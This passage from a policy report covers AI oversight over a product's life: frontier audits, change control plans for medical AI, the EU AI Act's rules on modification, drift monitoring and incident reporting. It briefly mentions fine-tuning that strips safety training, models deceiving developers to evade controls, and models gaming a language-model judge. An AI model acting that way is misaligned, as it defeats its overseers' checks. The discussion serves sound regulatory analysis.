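The experiment weakens one argument for sending more systems to notified bodies. An outside assessor whom the provider selects and pays may be little better than internal control, unless somebody checks the assessor's work. Accreditation bodies do some of this, but few repeat an assessor's tests on a random sample of products.

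### Auditing frontier developers

Outside checks of the most capable AI models are even less developed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) reported that most outside assessments relied on public information and products that anyone could use. When a developer gives an assessor more access, it usually does so under a private contract whose terms the public rarely sees. The developer can influence when the work is done, what it covers and whether the assessor may publish the results.

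Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for such audits. At the first level, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. They consider this level the best of current practice and recommend it as a minimum for frontier AI. At the second, which they want the leading developers to reach soon, the auditor uses more confidential information, relies less on the company's own statements and looks more broadly at how the company manages risk. The top two levels are not yet feasible. At the fourth, the auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company.

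PIP shows why the level of an audit matters. An evaluator at the lowest level might test a model that the company supplies for the purpose and find its safeguards adequate. Meanwhile, the company could be running a version without those safeguards for its own staff, or protecting the model's weights so poorly that someone could steal them. To discover either problem, the auditor would need to examine internal systems and records and interview employees.

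Auditors also lack agreed criteria. They can compare a company's conduct with its own safety framework. California's SB 53 lets an official make the same comparison but doesn't require an independent audit. The EU's Code of Practice gives outside evaluators a role, but two competent auditors could still use different tests and reach different conclusions about the same model.

Brundage and colleagues would reduce conflicts of interest by making auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between a developer and an audit firm. They also want a body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the one that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since 2002. They call for urgent work on alternatives to the current way of paying auditors, but don't propose a specific replacement. Assigning auditors at random, as in Gujarat, would be difficult while so few organisations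 have the necessary skills, though a central fund could still pay them. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI or insure against its risks, so some could gain from a larger market for audits. That is a reason to look carefully at who would pay for the proposed audits and set their standards, though it doesn't make the paper's account of the present gaps wrong.

Even a thorough audit of a frontier developer can go out of date within days or weeks, because the company keeps adjusting its models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend that every finding state the conditions under which it holds and expire automatically when those conditions change. Major releases and serious incidents would trigger a new review, and automated checks would detect smaller changes between reviews.

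## Approving systems that will change

A certificate or clearance applies to the version of a product that somebody examined. Brundage and colleagues want findings about frontier AI to expire when the system changes, but a regulator also has to decide which changes are big enough to need a new approval. If every change needs one, firms may leave known faults in place to avoid the cost and delay. If very few changes need one, the product on sale may have little in common with the approved version after a few years.

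### Four kinds of change

The retina software could change in four ways after its approval:

- *Retraining.* The developer trains the model again, usually on newer or more varied photographs. All the weights may change, although the product looks the same to its users. Some systems retrain themselves automatically while in use.
- *Updating.* The developer changes the software around the model, such as the filter that rejects blurred photographs, or replaces the model with a different one.
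- *Modification by others.* A hospital *fine-tunes* the model, which means training the finished model further on its own patients, or uses it to look for another disease.
- *Drift.* Nobody touches the software, but it becomes less accurate because the clinics buy new cameras or start seeing different patients.

A developer decides when to retrain or update a model, so a regulator can attach duties to that decision. But the developer may never learn that a hospital has fine-tuned the model, and the model can drift without anyone choosing to change it.

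### Freezing the approved version

Aviation regulators approve a fixed version of a system's software. When a manufacturer changes that software, its engineers work out which requirements and lines of code the change affects, then repeat the checks on those parts. The draft machine-learning standard, ED-324, keeps to this approach by excluding models that adapt in service.

The approach takes much less work for ordinary software than for a neural network. If engineers change the altitude at which the wheel warning sounds, they can show that the rest of the program is unaffected and keep most of the old evidence. Retraining the runway network could alter its answer to any image, so the developer has to test the whole network again.

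American medical device law also starts from a fixed version of the product. A manufacturer generally has to file a new submission before making a change that affects the device's intended use or could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. This rule only works if the manufacturer recognises that a change is significant and reports it. In aviation, Boeing did not do this properly when it extended MCAS to low speeds.

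Freezing a model does not prevent drift, and it can prolong the harm drift causes. The usual remedy is to retrain the model, and a firm that needs a new approval for this may delay retraining.

### Approving changes in advance

In December 2022 Congress gave device makers another option, the *predetermined change control plan*. The manufacturer describes future changes in its submission and explains how it will test each one. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without filing again. The U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360e–4* requires the device to be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a firm can't get a weak product approved by promising to improve it. The option is open to all kinds of devices, not only AI.

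The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains the three parts a plan for an AI device should contain. The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025 and kept all three.

| Part of the plan | What it contains | How this might apply to the retina software |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change and the performance it should achieve | Retrain once a year to reduce false alarms; accept photographs from two more cameras |
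| Modification protocol | How the firm will collect data, retrain, test and release each version, with pass marks set in advance | Test every version on patients from clinics that supplied no training data |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their cumulative effect | Training for fewer false alarms might make the software miss more ill patients, especially with the new cameras |

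The FDA recommends that a firm propose a small number of specific changes. The firm should state whether people or software will install them, and whether every customer will get the same version. If a new version misses its pass mark and the firm can't resolve the failure, it should record the failure and not release the version.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is an alarm for intensive-care patients. The plan lets the manufacturer retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as its sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original device's. After retraining, the manufacturer finds that the model can also predict when a patient will soon become unstable. It would need a new submission to advertise this, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions. In another example, a firm makes a change that its plan allows but has to use a different method of establishing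 the right answers for the test. That also requires a new submission, because the FDA approved the test along with the change.

Departing from the plan generally makes the device legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", and the FDA can then have it seized or seek a court order. Planned changes must stay within the intended use, although a firm may, for example, tune the device for a particular group of patients it already covers. The list of acceptable changes in *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) is too broad because it includes slight adaptations of the intended use.

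Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease, was updated under such a plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same targets for overall sensitivity and specificity as the original. It also could not do worse than the previous version by more than a certain margin in subgroups of patients.

The FDA reviews the test methods and pass marks in advance and can reject them, but it doesn't check each result before release. The manufacturer runs the tests and decides whether the new version passed, though inspectors may look at the records later.

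### How many devices have a plan

Few manufacturers have used predetermined change control plans. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, identified 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Of these, 43 (5.4 per cent) had a plan, as Eglovitch (2026) reported in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. Dabek and colleagues consider the low uptake a missed opportunity but could not identify what deterred manufacturers.

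Other researchers have counted more. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024 (16.7 per cent). *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, which reviewed radiology devices up to April 2026, found 34 with a plan, 22 of them cleared in 2025. The 28 devices from 2024 and the 22 from 2025 already total 50, more than Dabek and colleagues found in three years.

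Inconsistent records may explain part of the difference. For nine of the 34 radiology devices, the FDA's database did not match the device's public summary, and the reviewers had to resolve the mismatch manually. In all three counts, most AI devices have no plan, though the radiology figures suggest that more firms began using plans after the FDA finalised its guidance in December 2024.

The public descriptions of these plans are uneven. Dabek and colleagues found that 72 per cent of them contained all four elements they looked for: a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way of notifying users. The radiology review scored summaries against the FDA's guidance. The average was five out of eight, and scores ranged from zero to eight. None of the summaries described continuous monitoring of performance or the amount of drift that would trigger retraining. The confidential plans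 may be better, since manufacturers can leave trade secrets out of the public summary, but a hospital can see only the summary.

### A legal trigger: substantial modification

The EU's AI Act relies on the provider to notice when a change to a system requires a new conformity assessment. A *substantial modification* is a change, made after the system goes on the market, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment. It must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter its intended purpose. The modified system counts as new and needs its own conformity assessment. According to the EU's general guide to product rules, the provider doesn't have to repeat tests on aspects that the change doesn't affect.

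If a system continues to learn in use, changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and recorded them in the technical file. This rule resembles the American plan, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed the description of future changes must be.

The two systems also differ in who reviews that description. The FDA reviews an American plan before authorising it. For most uses in Annex III, such as hiring, the provider assesses itself, so the same firm writes the list of foreseen changes and decides whether it is adequate. An authority could check much more against "retraining each January on applications of the same kind, with a gap of at most five points between men and women" than against "periodic retraining to maintain performance", which might cover almost any change.

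Schnurr, a professor of information systems, works through several versions of this problem in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), an issue paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE. These versions involve a retailer that buys software to rank applicants for entry-level jobs.

| Change | Is it a substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| The retailer also uses it to judge current staff for promotion, with attendance records and video analysis | Probably, if the first assessment did not anticipate this |
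| The retailer uses it for all its vacancies | Unclear |
| The retailer retrains it on the past year's applications, and results shift slightly between groups | Unclear |
| The retailer changes the scoring weights and the cut-off in the vendor's settings menu | Unclear, although no code or training data has changed |
| The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model | Depends on whether the first assessment anticipated it |

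Article 96 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to write guidelines on substantial modification, which its AI Office was still preparing in June 2026. Schnurr recommends including worked examples of changes that do and don't count, as EU guidance on medical software already does. Schnurr also argues that routine updates should normally not count, because firms might otherwise stop improving their products. The paper is part of a CERRE series that received support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, and such companies could gain from a narrow rule. The concern about discouraging improvements is still reasonable, because a firm that has to repeat its assessment to correct a bias may delay the correction.

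Article 17 requires providers to have procedures for managing modifications, and clause 9.3 of the draft EN 18286 covers these procedures. An auditor can therefore ask for the procedure and for a record of why the firm made a particular decision, such as treating last month's retraining as a foreseen change.

### Who is responsible for a modified model

If a customer substantially modifies a high-risk system, the customer becomes its provider, with all of a provider's duties. The retailer that began judging its own staff would probably have to carry out a conformity assessment. The original vendor must help by providing information and technical access. But the Act does not appear to require the retailer to tell the vendor about the change, as Schnurr notes, so the vendor could go on monitoring a product that the retailer no longer uses in its original form.

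For general-purpose models, the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 use computing power as an indicative test of when a firm that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model. It does if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. The firm's duties then cover only the modification, unless the model poses systemic risk. If the firm can't find out how much computing power the original took, the cutoff is a third of the Act's threshold for that type of model.

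Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less computation than this threshold. Suppose training the original model took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, so the threshold is 10²⁵. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter (weight) for each token, or fragment of text. Fine-tuning a model with 200 billion parameters on 50 million tokens would take about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly 1/170,000 of the threshold.

A small modification can still make a model much more dangerous. Qi and colleagues (2023) removed much of the safety training from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. Computing power is easy to measure, and the high threshold spares thousands of small firms from the duties of a model provider, but the computing power used for a modification is a poor guide to whether it is safe. A firm that builds a high-risk product on the modified model still has to meet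 the Act's requirements for that product, but someone who strips the safeguards from a freely available model and republishes it may have no duties as a model provider.

### Certifying the update process

Carmakers issue too many software updates for an authority to approve each one. Under UN Regulation No. 156, in force since January 2021, the authority instead certifies the manufacturer's *software update management system*, meaning its procedures for preparing, checking and recording updates. The certificate lasts up to three years. In the EU, new vehicle types have needed one since July 2022, and all new vehicles since July 2024.

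Before the maker of the driverless shuttle sends out an update, its procedures must let it:

- identify the old and new versions and confirm that nobody has tampered with the files;
- find out which other systems in the vehicle depend on the software;
- determine which vehicles should receive the update and whether it is compatible with them;
- assess and record whether the update affects anything that an authority approved, or adds or alters a function.

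The manufacturer uses the certified process to identify updates that affect the approval, and must take those back to the authority. If a wireless update fails, the vehicle must be able to return to the previous version or to a safe state.

Suppose the manufacturer retrains the shuttle's pedestrian detector, and the new version detects people at 11.5 metres instead of 12. The shuttle needs 11.7 metres to stop, so the argument in its safety case no longer holds. Excellent update procedures would let the manufacturer identify which shuttles had the new detector and quickly restore the old one, but Regulation No. 156 does not specify a test that would reveal the shorter detection range. The new rules on automated driving have to provide a way to find it, through the safety case and monitoring in service.

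In 2017 the FDA began a pilot programme for medical software with nine companies to explore whether it could assess a developer's general excellence and then review that developer's products more lightly. It ended the pilot in 2022 and concluded that the approach would need new legislation.

### When small losses add up

An approval rule that works for each update can still fail over a series of them. Suppose a diagnostic model detects 92 per cent of ill patients when the regulator approves it, and the rule allows each update to detect up to one percentage point fewer than the version before. After *n* updates, the model could detect as few as 92 − *n* per cent of ill patients.

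| Version | Sensitivity | Ill patients missed per 1,000 | At most one point below its predecessor? | At most two points below the original? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92% | 80 | – | – |
| Update 1 | 91% | 90 | Yes | Yes |
| Update 2 | 90% | 100 | Yes | Yes |
| Update 3 | 89% | 110 | Yes | No |
| Update 10 | 82% | 180 | Yes | No |

Each update passes when compared with the version before it, yet the tenth misses more than twice as many patients as the original. Performance can decline in the same way along a chain of 510(k) devices, but software that a firm updates every month could decline that much in ten months.

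The last column adds two safeguards. A *fixed reference* means comparing every version with the one the regulator approved. A *limit on cumulative change* caps the total loss, here at two points. Together they set a minimum of 90 per cent, so the firm can't release the third update without improving it or asking for a new approval.

A fixed reference is not enough if the product has improved. If a later version reaches 95 per cent and doctors come to rely on it, the next update could drop to 90 per cent and still pass. The FDA therefore recommends testing each new version against both the original device and the last modified one. Both comparisons also matter for subgroups such as Fibresolve's. If a plan compares subgroups only with the previous version, results for older patients, for example, could worsen slightly with each update while the overall figure stays on target.

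Under US law, only the version of a device that the FDA cleared before any changes under the plan can serve as the predicate for another device. But if the FDA clears a changed version in a new submission, that version can also be a predicate, so later devices can be compared with it instead of the original.

A tighter limit on how much worse a new version may perform also requires a larger test. If the old and new versions disagree about 4 per cent of ill patients, the firm would need to test both on about 3,100 ill patients to show that the new version is no more than one percentage point worse. With a limit of two points, it would need about 800. (These figures assume a 2.5 per cent chance of passing a version that is worse by the full limit, and an 80 per cent chance of passing one that is equally good.) A firm may want to reuse such an expensive test set, but its engineers would gradually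 learn which changes improve the score on those particular patients. The FDA asks how the firm will prevent this.

The test set can also become outdated. If most clinics have new cameras, good results on old photographs prove little. The firm can keep a working copy of the original version and run both versions on new photographs, to compare them on the same patients.

The AI Act has no explicit limit on cumulative change. Schnurr suggests that the AI Office consider periodically checking whether a series of small updates adds up to a substantial modification, but warns about the extra burden. That burden should be modest for a provider that has kept its original version and test results, since it would mainly have to run one more comparison.

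### Watching for drift

A firm can look for drift in the inputs, the outputs and the true outcomes. For the retina software, the inputs include the make of camera, the brightness of the photographs and the patients' ages. The main output is the share of patients it flags, which was 243 out of 1,000 in the original test. Both inputs and outputs are cheap to track and available immediately.

They show that something has changed, but not whether the software has become less accurate. If it starts flagging 300 patients in every 1,000, the new cameras may be causing errors, or more patients may be ill. Sometimes the change is so abrupt that a hospital doesn't wait to find out. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, because the pandemic had changed the hospital's patients and the model was producing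 spurious alerts (Finlayson et al., 2021).

To measure accuracy, the firm needs the true outcomes, which it often learns late or never. When the retina software flags a patient, a specialist confirms or rejects the finding. But a patient it clears goes home, and if the software was wrong, nobody may know until the patient starts to lose sight, perhaps years later and at a different clinic. The firm learns about false alarms much sooner than about missed cases, which do more harm.

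One remedy is to have specialists re-examine a random sample of the photographs that the software cleared. In the original test, seven of the 757 cleared patients were ill. If the number of missed cases doubled, the software's sensitivity would fall from 93 to 86 per cent, but a sample of 100 cleared patients would on average contain only about two missed cases instead of one. A sample of 1,000 would contain about 18 instead of nine, which is much easier to notice but means paying specialists to read 1,000 photographs.

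For some systems, the outcome that would show whether a prediction was right never occurs. An employer never learns how well a rejected applicant would have done the job. A sepsis warning may lead doctors to treat a patient who then recovers, so a correct warning looks like a false alarm in the records. If the developer retrains the model on those records, the model may stop issuing warnings for patients like those its warnings helped.

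Another firm's approved update can also cause drift. In an example from Schnurr, a hospital uses one vendor's program to estimate patients' risk before surgery, and another vendor's program uses that estimate to decide how soon to raise an alarm on the ward. The first vendor recalibrates its model under a plan it declared in advance, and the estimates become more accurate. But the ward software was tuned to the old estimates, so it may now raise alarms too late, even though its own vendor has changed nothing and may not know about the update.

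Monitoring helps only if somebody acts on it. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will detect a decline in performance for particular groups of patients, how they will respond, and whether they have criteria for returning to an earlier version. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to do *post-market monitoring*, which means collecting and reviewing data on a product's performance in use. A useful plan would set a threshold for action and name the person responsible. For example, it could require the head of clinical safety to suspend the retina software if specialists find more than 15 missed cases in a sample of 1,000.

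### General-purpose models

General-purpose models change faster than most of these methods allow for. If a developer released a new model every two weeks, a hospital that took eight weeks to test one would finish after about four newer models had come out.

The EU's Code of Practice lets developers assess a new model less fully if it is similarly safe to, or safer than, a "safe reference model". The reference model must generally have gone through the full assessment itself. This requirement limits the gradual decline in safety that can come from comparing each version only with the last, if the developer's tests can detect a difference in risk.

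Firms that build on these models have a further problem, because a general-purpose assistant usually lacks the intended purpose and assessed version that a change plan or a test of substantial modification starts from. Schnurr describes a company that uses such an assistant to build a tool for filtering CVs, which makes the company the provider of a high-risk system. The company's position is less clear if it gives the assistant to all its staff and the personnel department starts using it to summarise and compare candidates. If that counts as a new high-risk system, many ordinary employers could become providers without realising it. If it doesn't, applicants may lose the Act's protection because the employer used a general tool instead of a specialised one.

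The supplier can also change the model inside a finished product. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. Its accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84 to 51 per cent, partly because the later version was less likely to follow an instruction to reason step by step. The model's behaviour had changed more than its ability, but a product that relied on the old behaviour would still have failed.

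If the hiring firm's ranking software sends each application to a supplier's model, the supplier could change the model without the firm knowing, and the firm couldn't then judge whether the change was substantial. The firm can ask for a fixed version, a notice period before the supplier withdraws it, and time to repeat its tests on the replacement. It can also run the same few hundred invented applications through the software every day, which would reveal many unannounced changes. The AI Act requires the firm and its supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the firm needs to comply. But the Act has few provisions on how they should notify each other of changes, according to Schnurr, and a small customer may have little power to negotiate.

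Faster testing might help firms keep up. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) reports that the FDA's 2026 discussion paper on generative AI suggests manufacturers could rerun benchmarks on modified devices. Developers increasingly use one language model to grade another's answers, which takes minutes instead of weeks. However, models trained to score well with such a judge can do so without giving better medical advice, and judges from different companies may make the same errors. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* therefore proposes that manufacturers document an independent clinical evaluation of any update that a language model helped to select under a change control plan. Such an evaluation could easily take longer than the interval between two releases of a supplier's model, so a medical product would probably have to skip some releases.

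## How incidents lead to new rules

If a developer fixes its own product but the rule that allowed the fault stays the same, another firm may make the same mistake. To prevent this, regulators have to hear about failures, find the causes, make every affected firm correct the fault and, if necessary, rewrite the rule. Aviation authorities have the most practice at this. They can order a repair within weeks, but revising the underlying standard can take two decades.

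### From a sudden drop to a binding order

Many countries separate accident investigators from the authority that approved the aircraft, because that authority might otherwise have to criticise its own decisions. Under international aviation rules, investigators look for causes to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame. They can recommend changes but can't order them. In the United States, the Transportation Department must answer a recommendation from the National Transportation Safety Board within 90 days and give reasons if it refuses.

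Accidents are rare, so regulators also collect reports of smaller failures. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives the example of the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a confidential system that NASA runs for the FAA. The FAA usually waives the penalty for a pilot who breaks a rule by accident and reports it within ten days, because it would not otherwise get the information.

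A regulator makes a repair compulsory by issuing an *airworthiness directive*, which describes an unsafe condition and what owners must do about it to keep flying the aircraft.

On 30 October 2025, an Airbus A320 operating as JetBlue flight 1230 pitched down without a command from the pilots. The law firm Clyde & Co's commentary, *Airbus safety issues demonstrate airlines resilience to minimise disruption* (2025), reports 15 injuries and a diversion to Tampa. Airbus (2025) concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data the flight controls depend on. According to Airbus' *Alert Operators Transmission* (2025), a computer that helps control the aircraft's pitch and roll was vulnerable when it ran software version L104. In the worst case, the computer could have moved the elevators on the tail enough to overload the aircraft's structure.

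Airbus sent that alert to airlines on 28 November, and EASA issued an emergency directive the same day. EASA's *AD No.: 2025-0268-E* (2025) called for replacing the affected computer with one running version L103+. In effect, airlines went back to older software, because an update had introduced the weakness (EASA, 2026). The FAA sent its own emergency order to all known US owners and operators, then published it as a rule effective on 6 January 2026. About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected, and FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue* soon reported that fewer than 100 still needed the modification.

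EASA consulted the public only afterwards, on a replacement directive that clarified the order and allowed other ways of complying. It had acted on a preliminary assessment by Airbus, which called the computer a "possible contributing factor". Waiting for proof would have made little sense when the fix was quick and the worst case was the loss of an aircraft. (The replacement, EASA's *AD 2026-0134* (2026), still describes the rest of the flight as "uneventful", which is hard to reconcile with the injuries and the diversion.)

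The order worked because Airbus knew which aircraft had L104 and the authorities could reach their owners. A regulator that found a dangerous fault in one version of the ranking software would have more trouble finding the employers that use it. The EU's database will list many high-risk AI systems, but private employers don't have to register their use of them.

Standards change much more slowly than directives. The aviation industry published DO-178B in 1992 and replaced it with DO-178C in 2011, and the FAA formally recognised the new text in 2013. Meanwhile, regulators covered new programming methods with guidance and project-by-project agreements. Part of the delay is justified, because a directive deals with one fault in one part, whereas a new software standard affects every manufacturer's tools, training and unfinished projects. The 2011 revision also put some newer techniques in separate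 supplements, which a committee can update without revising the main text.

### What device reports leave out

American medical device manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused, normally within 30 days. They must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury. When a manufacturer has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, it must report within five working days. The reports go into an FDA database called MAUDE.

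*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 823 AI devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the reports. These counts don't show that the two products were the most dangerous, because the database doesn't record how often anyone used them, and their makers may have reported more diligently.

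None of the reports gave the location of the event, and 32 per cent had no date, compared with 22 per cent for medical devices in general. The categories could mislead. Both reported deaths involved users of the glucose monitor, but each report either stated that the death was unrelated to the device or gave no sign of a link. Some events classed as malfunctions were user mistakes, such as inserting an expired cartridge of test strips. A remote heart monitor that had failed to send emergency alerts, however, appeared in only two reports.

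Better forms would fix some of this, but they would still miss failures that only show up across many cases. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that estimates an 80 per cent chance of disease for each of 100 patients, when only 30 have it. The device is badly wrong, but a doctor who sees one healthy patient with that score has nothing to report, because one in five such patients should be healthy even if the device is accurate. Reports on single cases can also miss drift and unequal error rates between groups. Babic and colleagues therefore suggest that manufacturers report every three months on significant changes to their training data or to the conditions in which their devices are used.

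Recalls don't depend entirely on this database, because manufacturers can also find faults through their own tests and the complaints they receive. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined AI devices cleared up to July 2023 and found that 5.2 per cent had reported adverse events and 5.8 per cent had been recalled.

### The AI Act's duty to report

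EU AI Act's *Article 73* requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authority of the country where they happened. A serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU legal duties that protect fundamental rights;
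- serious harm to property or the environment.

The provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its system and the harm, and normally within 15 days of learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for disrupted infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which affects people in several member states. The first report may be incomplete. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures, which under EU product law can include ordering a recall.

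The provider investigates its own system, assesses the risk and corrects the fault, and by default no independent body investigates the incident. Airbus also diagnosed its own computer, but aviation has a separate investigator that can check such a diagnosis. Article 73 does protect evidence by requiring the provider to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause. A firm that has kept a copy of the faulty version and its logs can more easily repair the product quickly without losing that evidence.

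The European Commission published *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) and a report form in September 2025, after the Act's 2 August deadline for the guidance. Under the draft, indirect harm includes harm from a doctor's wrong treatment decision based on software's faulty analysis of a scan. Only significant, large-scale interference with fundamental rights counts, and one example is recruitment software that excludes candidates because of their sex or ethnicity. The employer would have to tell the provider within 24 hours of identifying such an incident.

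The ranking software shows how hard that could be. A woman it ranks eleventh instead of ninth sees only a rejection, and the employer sees only a ranked list. Someone has to compare results for many men and women to find an incident to report, but the duty to report doesn't itself require that comparison.

*Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, still listed the guidance as a draft in August 2026. According to the page, the reporting duty will take effect at the same time as the other high-risk rules, in December 2027 or August 2028. For medical devices, the duty covers only breaches of fundamental rights, because device law already requires reports of injuries.

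### Frontier developers and near misses

California's SB 53 gives frontier developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act defines "critical safety incident" the same way but will give developers 72 hours to report one instead of 15 days.

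*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) sets out the definition's four parts, three of which require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury, even though by then the thief may have had the model for months. By contrast, signatories of the EU's Code of Practice must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, within five days. On 4 November 2025, the Commission issued a separate form for reporting serious incidents involving general-purpose models, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

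Article 73 covers actual harm but not near misses. Sidhu and colleagues note that some researchers want developers to report near misses too, because they can reveal a hazard before anyone is hurt. Others worry that the reports would overwhelm the authorities. MAUDE data lend some support to both views. About 91 per cent of its AI reports were malfunctions, and many were of little use, but they included the missing heart alerts. Requiring near-miss reports only when a repeat would be likely to cause serious harm, as the American test does, seems a reasonable way to limit the volume.

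Voluntary databases already accept near misses. The AI Incident Database takes submissions from the public, while the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor gathers cases from news reports. They can pick up harms that a developer missed or kept quiet. In one study of generative AI cloud services cited by Sidhu and colleagues, people rather than automated monitors reported 38 per cent of the incidents. But press coverage affects what these databases contain, so a rising count may only mean that journalists are more interested. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) that the databases also lack activity logs and details of the system and the tools it used. Without these, an analyst can seldom tell why an AI agent failed.

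### What a report needs before it can change a rule

To decide what to change, a regulator needs to know which version of the system failed, in what setting and why. It also needs a measure of how much people used the system, called *exposure*, to turn a count of incidents into a rate.

Suppose clinics report patients who lost some sight after the retina software had cleared them:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
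|---|---|---|
| Reports | 12 | 20 |
| Patients screened | 40,000 | 200,000 |
| Reports per 10,000 patients | 3 | 1 |

Version 2 has more reports but a third of the rate. Suppose that 12 of its 20 reports came from clinics that use a new camera and screened 10,000 patients in total. The rate at those clinics is 12 per 10,000, compared with about 0.4 per 10,000 at the others. A regulator who knew this could require a separate test for each type of camera, and would have no reason to withdraw version 2 everywhere.

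The comparison between versions could still be wrong. Patients may take years to lose their sight, so many of version 2's failures might not have been reported yet. If the share of failures that clinics reported was three times as large for version 1 as for version 2, the true rates would be equal. The regulator also needs a rule for whether repeats of the same failure count as one incident or many, a question Sidhu and colleagues raise. If the 12 camera cases counted as one, version 2 would have nine incidents instead of 20.

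Since January 2020, the EU's incident form for medical devices has included a measure of exposure, the number of devices placed on the market. Manufacturers enter this figure and the number of similar incidents for the current year and the three before it. Authorities use the two figures to estimate how likely the problem is, according to the European Commission's *Questions and Answers document regarding the Implementation of the new Manufacturer Incident* (2020).

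The European Commission's draft *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025) has fields for the software version, the cause and the estimated number of users affected, but none for the number of systems in service or the number of decisions they have made. The Commission could add one of these before it finalises the form. The number of decisions would be the better measure for software, since one copy of a ranking program might assess 50 applicants and another 50,000.

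### Four ways to keep a rule current

Each way of updating rules costs something in certainty for firms, or in accountability for whoever makes the change.

| Method | What firms can't be sure of | Who answers for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled review | Whether the text will change, though they know when to expect a decision | The legislature or standards body |
| Technical annex that can be amended separately | The details, though the main duties stay the same | The regulator, if the legislature doesn't object |
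| Guidance | How long the advice will last, and whether a court will accept it | The regulator alone |
| Expiry date | Whether the rule will still exist | The legislature if it renews the rule, possibly nobody if the rule lapses |

A rule can go through a scheduled review without changing. ISO's members review each standard at least every five years and can confirm the existing text. SB 53 requires California's technology department to recommend updates to definitions such as "frontier model" every year from 2027, but the updates take effect only if the legislature adopts them.

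The Commission can amend some of the AI Act's annexes and certain other details without a new law, which is faster. These details include the training-compute threshold for systemic risk, currently 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Parliament or the Council can block a change within three months, extend that period by another three, or revoke the Commission's power at any time. This keeps elected politicians involved without a full legislative procedure, but it covers only the details that legislators expected to become outdated.

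Guidance is even easier to revise, but the Article 73 guidance shows that a regulator can be late even when it works alone. Frequent revisions can also cause problems. The Commission published its new device incident form in December 2018 and had issued three updates by May 2020. Manufacturers had built the form into their computer systems, so the authorities agreed not to change its data structure again for a significant period.

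In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council removed the Commission's power to impose a template for post-market monitoring plans and told it to publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. Providers can tailor their plans more easily, but an authority can't penalise a firm merely for ignoring the template.

An expiry date forces a decision about whether to keep a rule, but a useful rule may lapse for unrelated reasons. A US law that protected companies when they shared information about cyberattacks expired on 30 September 2025, just before a government shutdown, and Congress took about six weeks to revive it. For AI, expiry dates seem best suited to emergency measures, while annexes seem better for numbers that will soon be out of date. In either case, the regulator still needs enough incident data to propose a better replacement.

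### A ban that followed public outcry

In the clearest recent case of AI misuse leading to a new rule, legislators changed a statute rather than a standard, code or guidance document. The July 2026 amendments to the AI Act banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The European Parliament and Council cited the widespread use of such systems since they adopted the Act. They did not name an incident, but in January 2026 xAI's chatbot, Grok, had caused an international outcry by producing sexualised images of real people on X.

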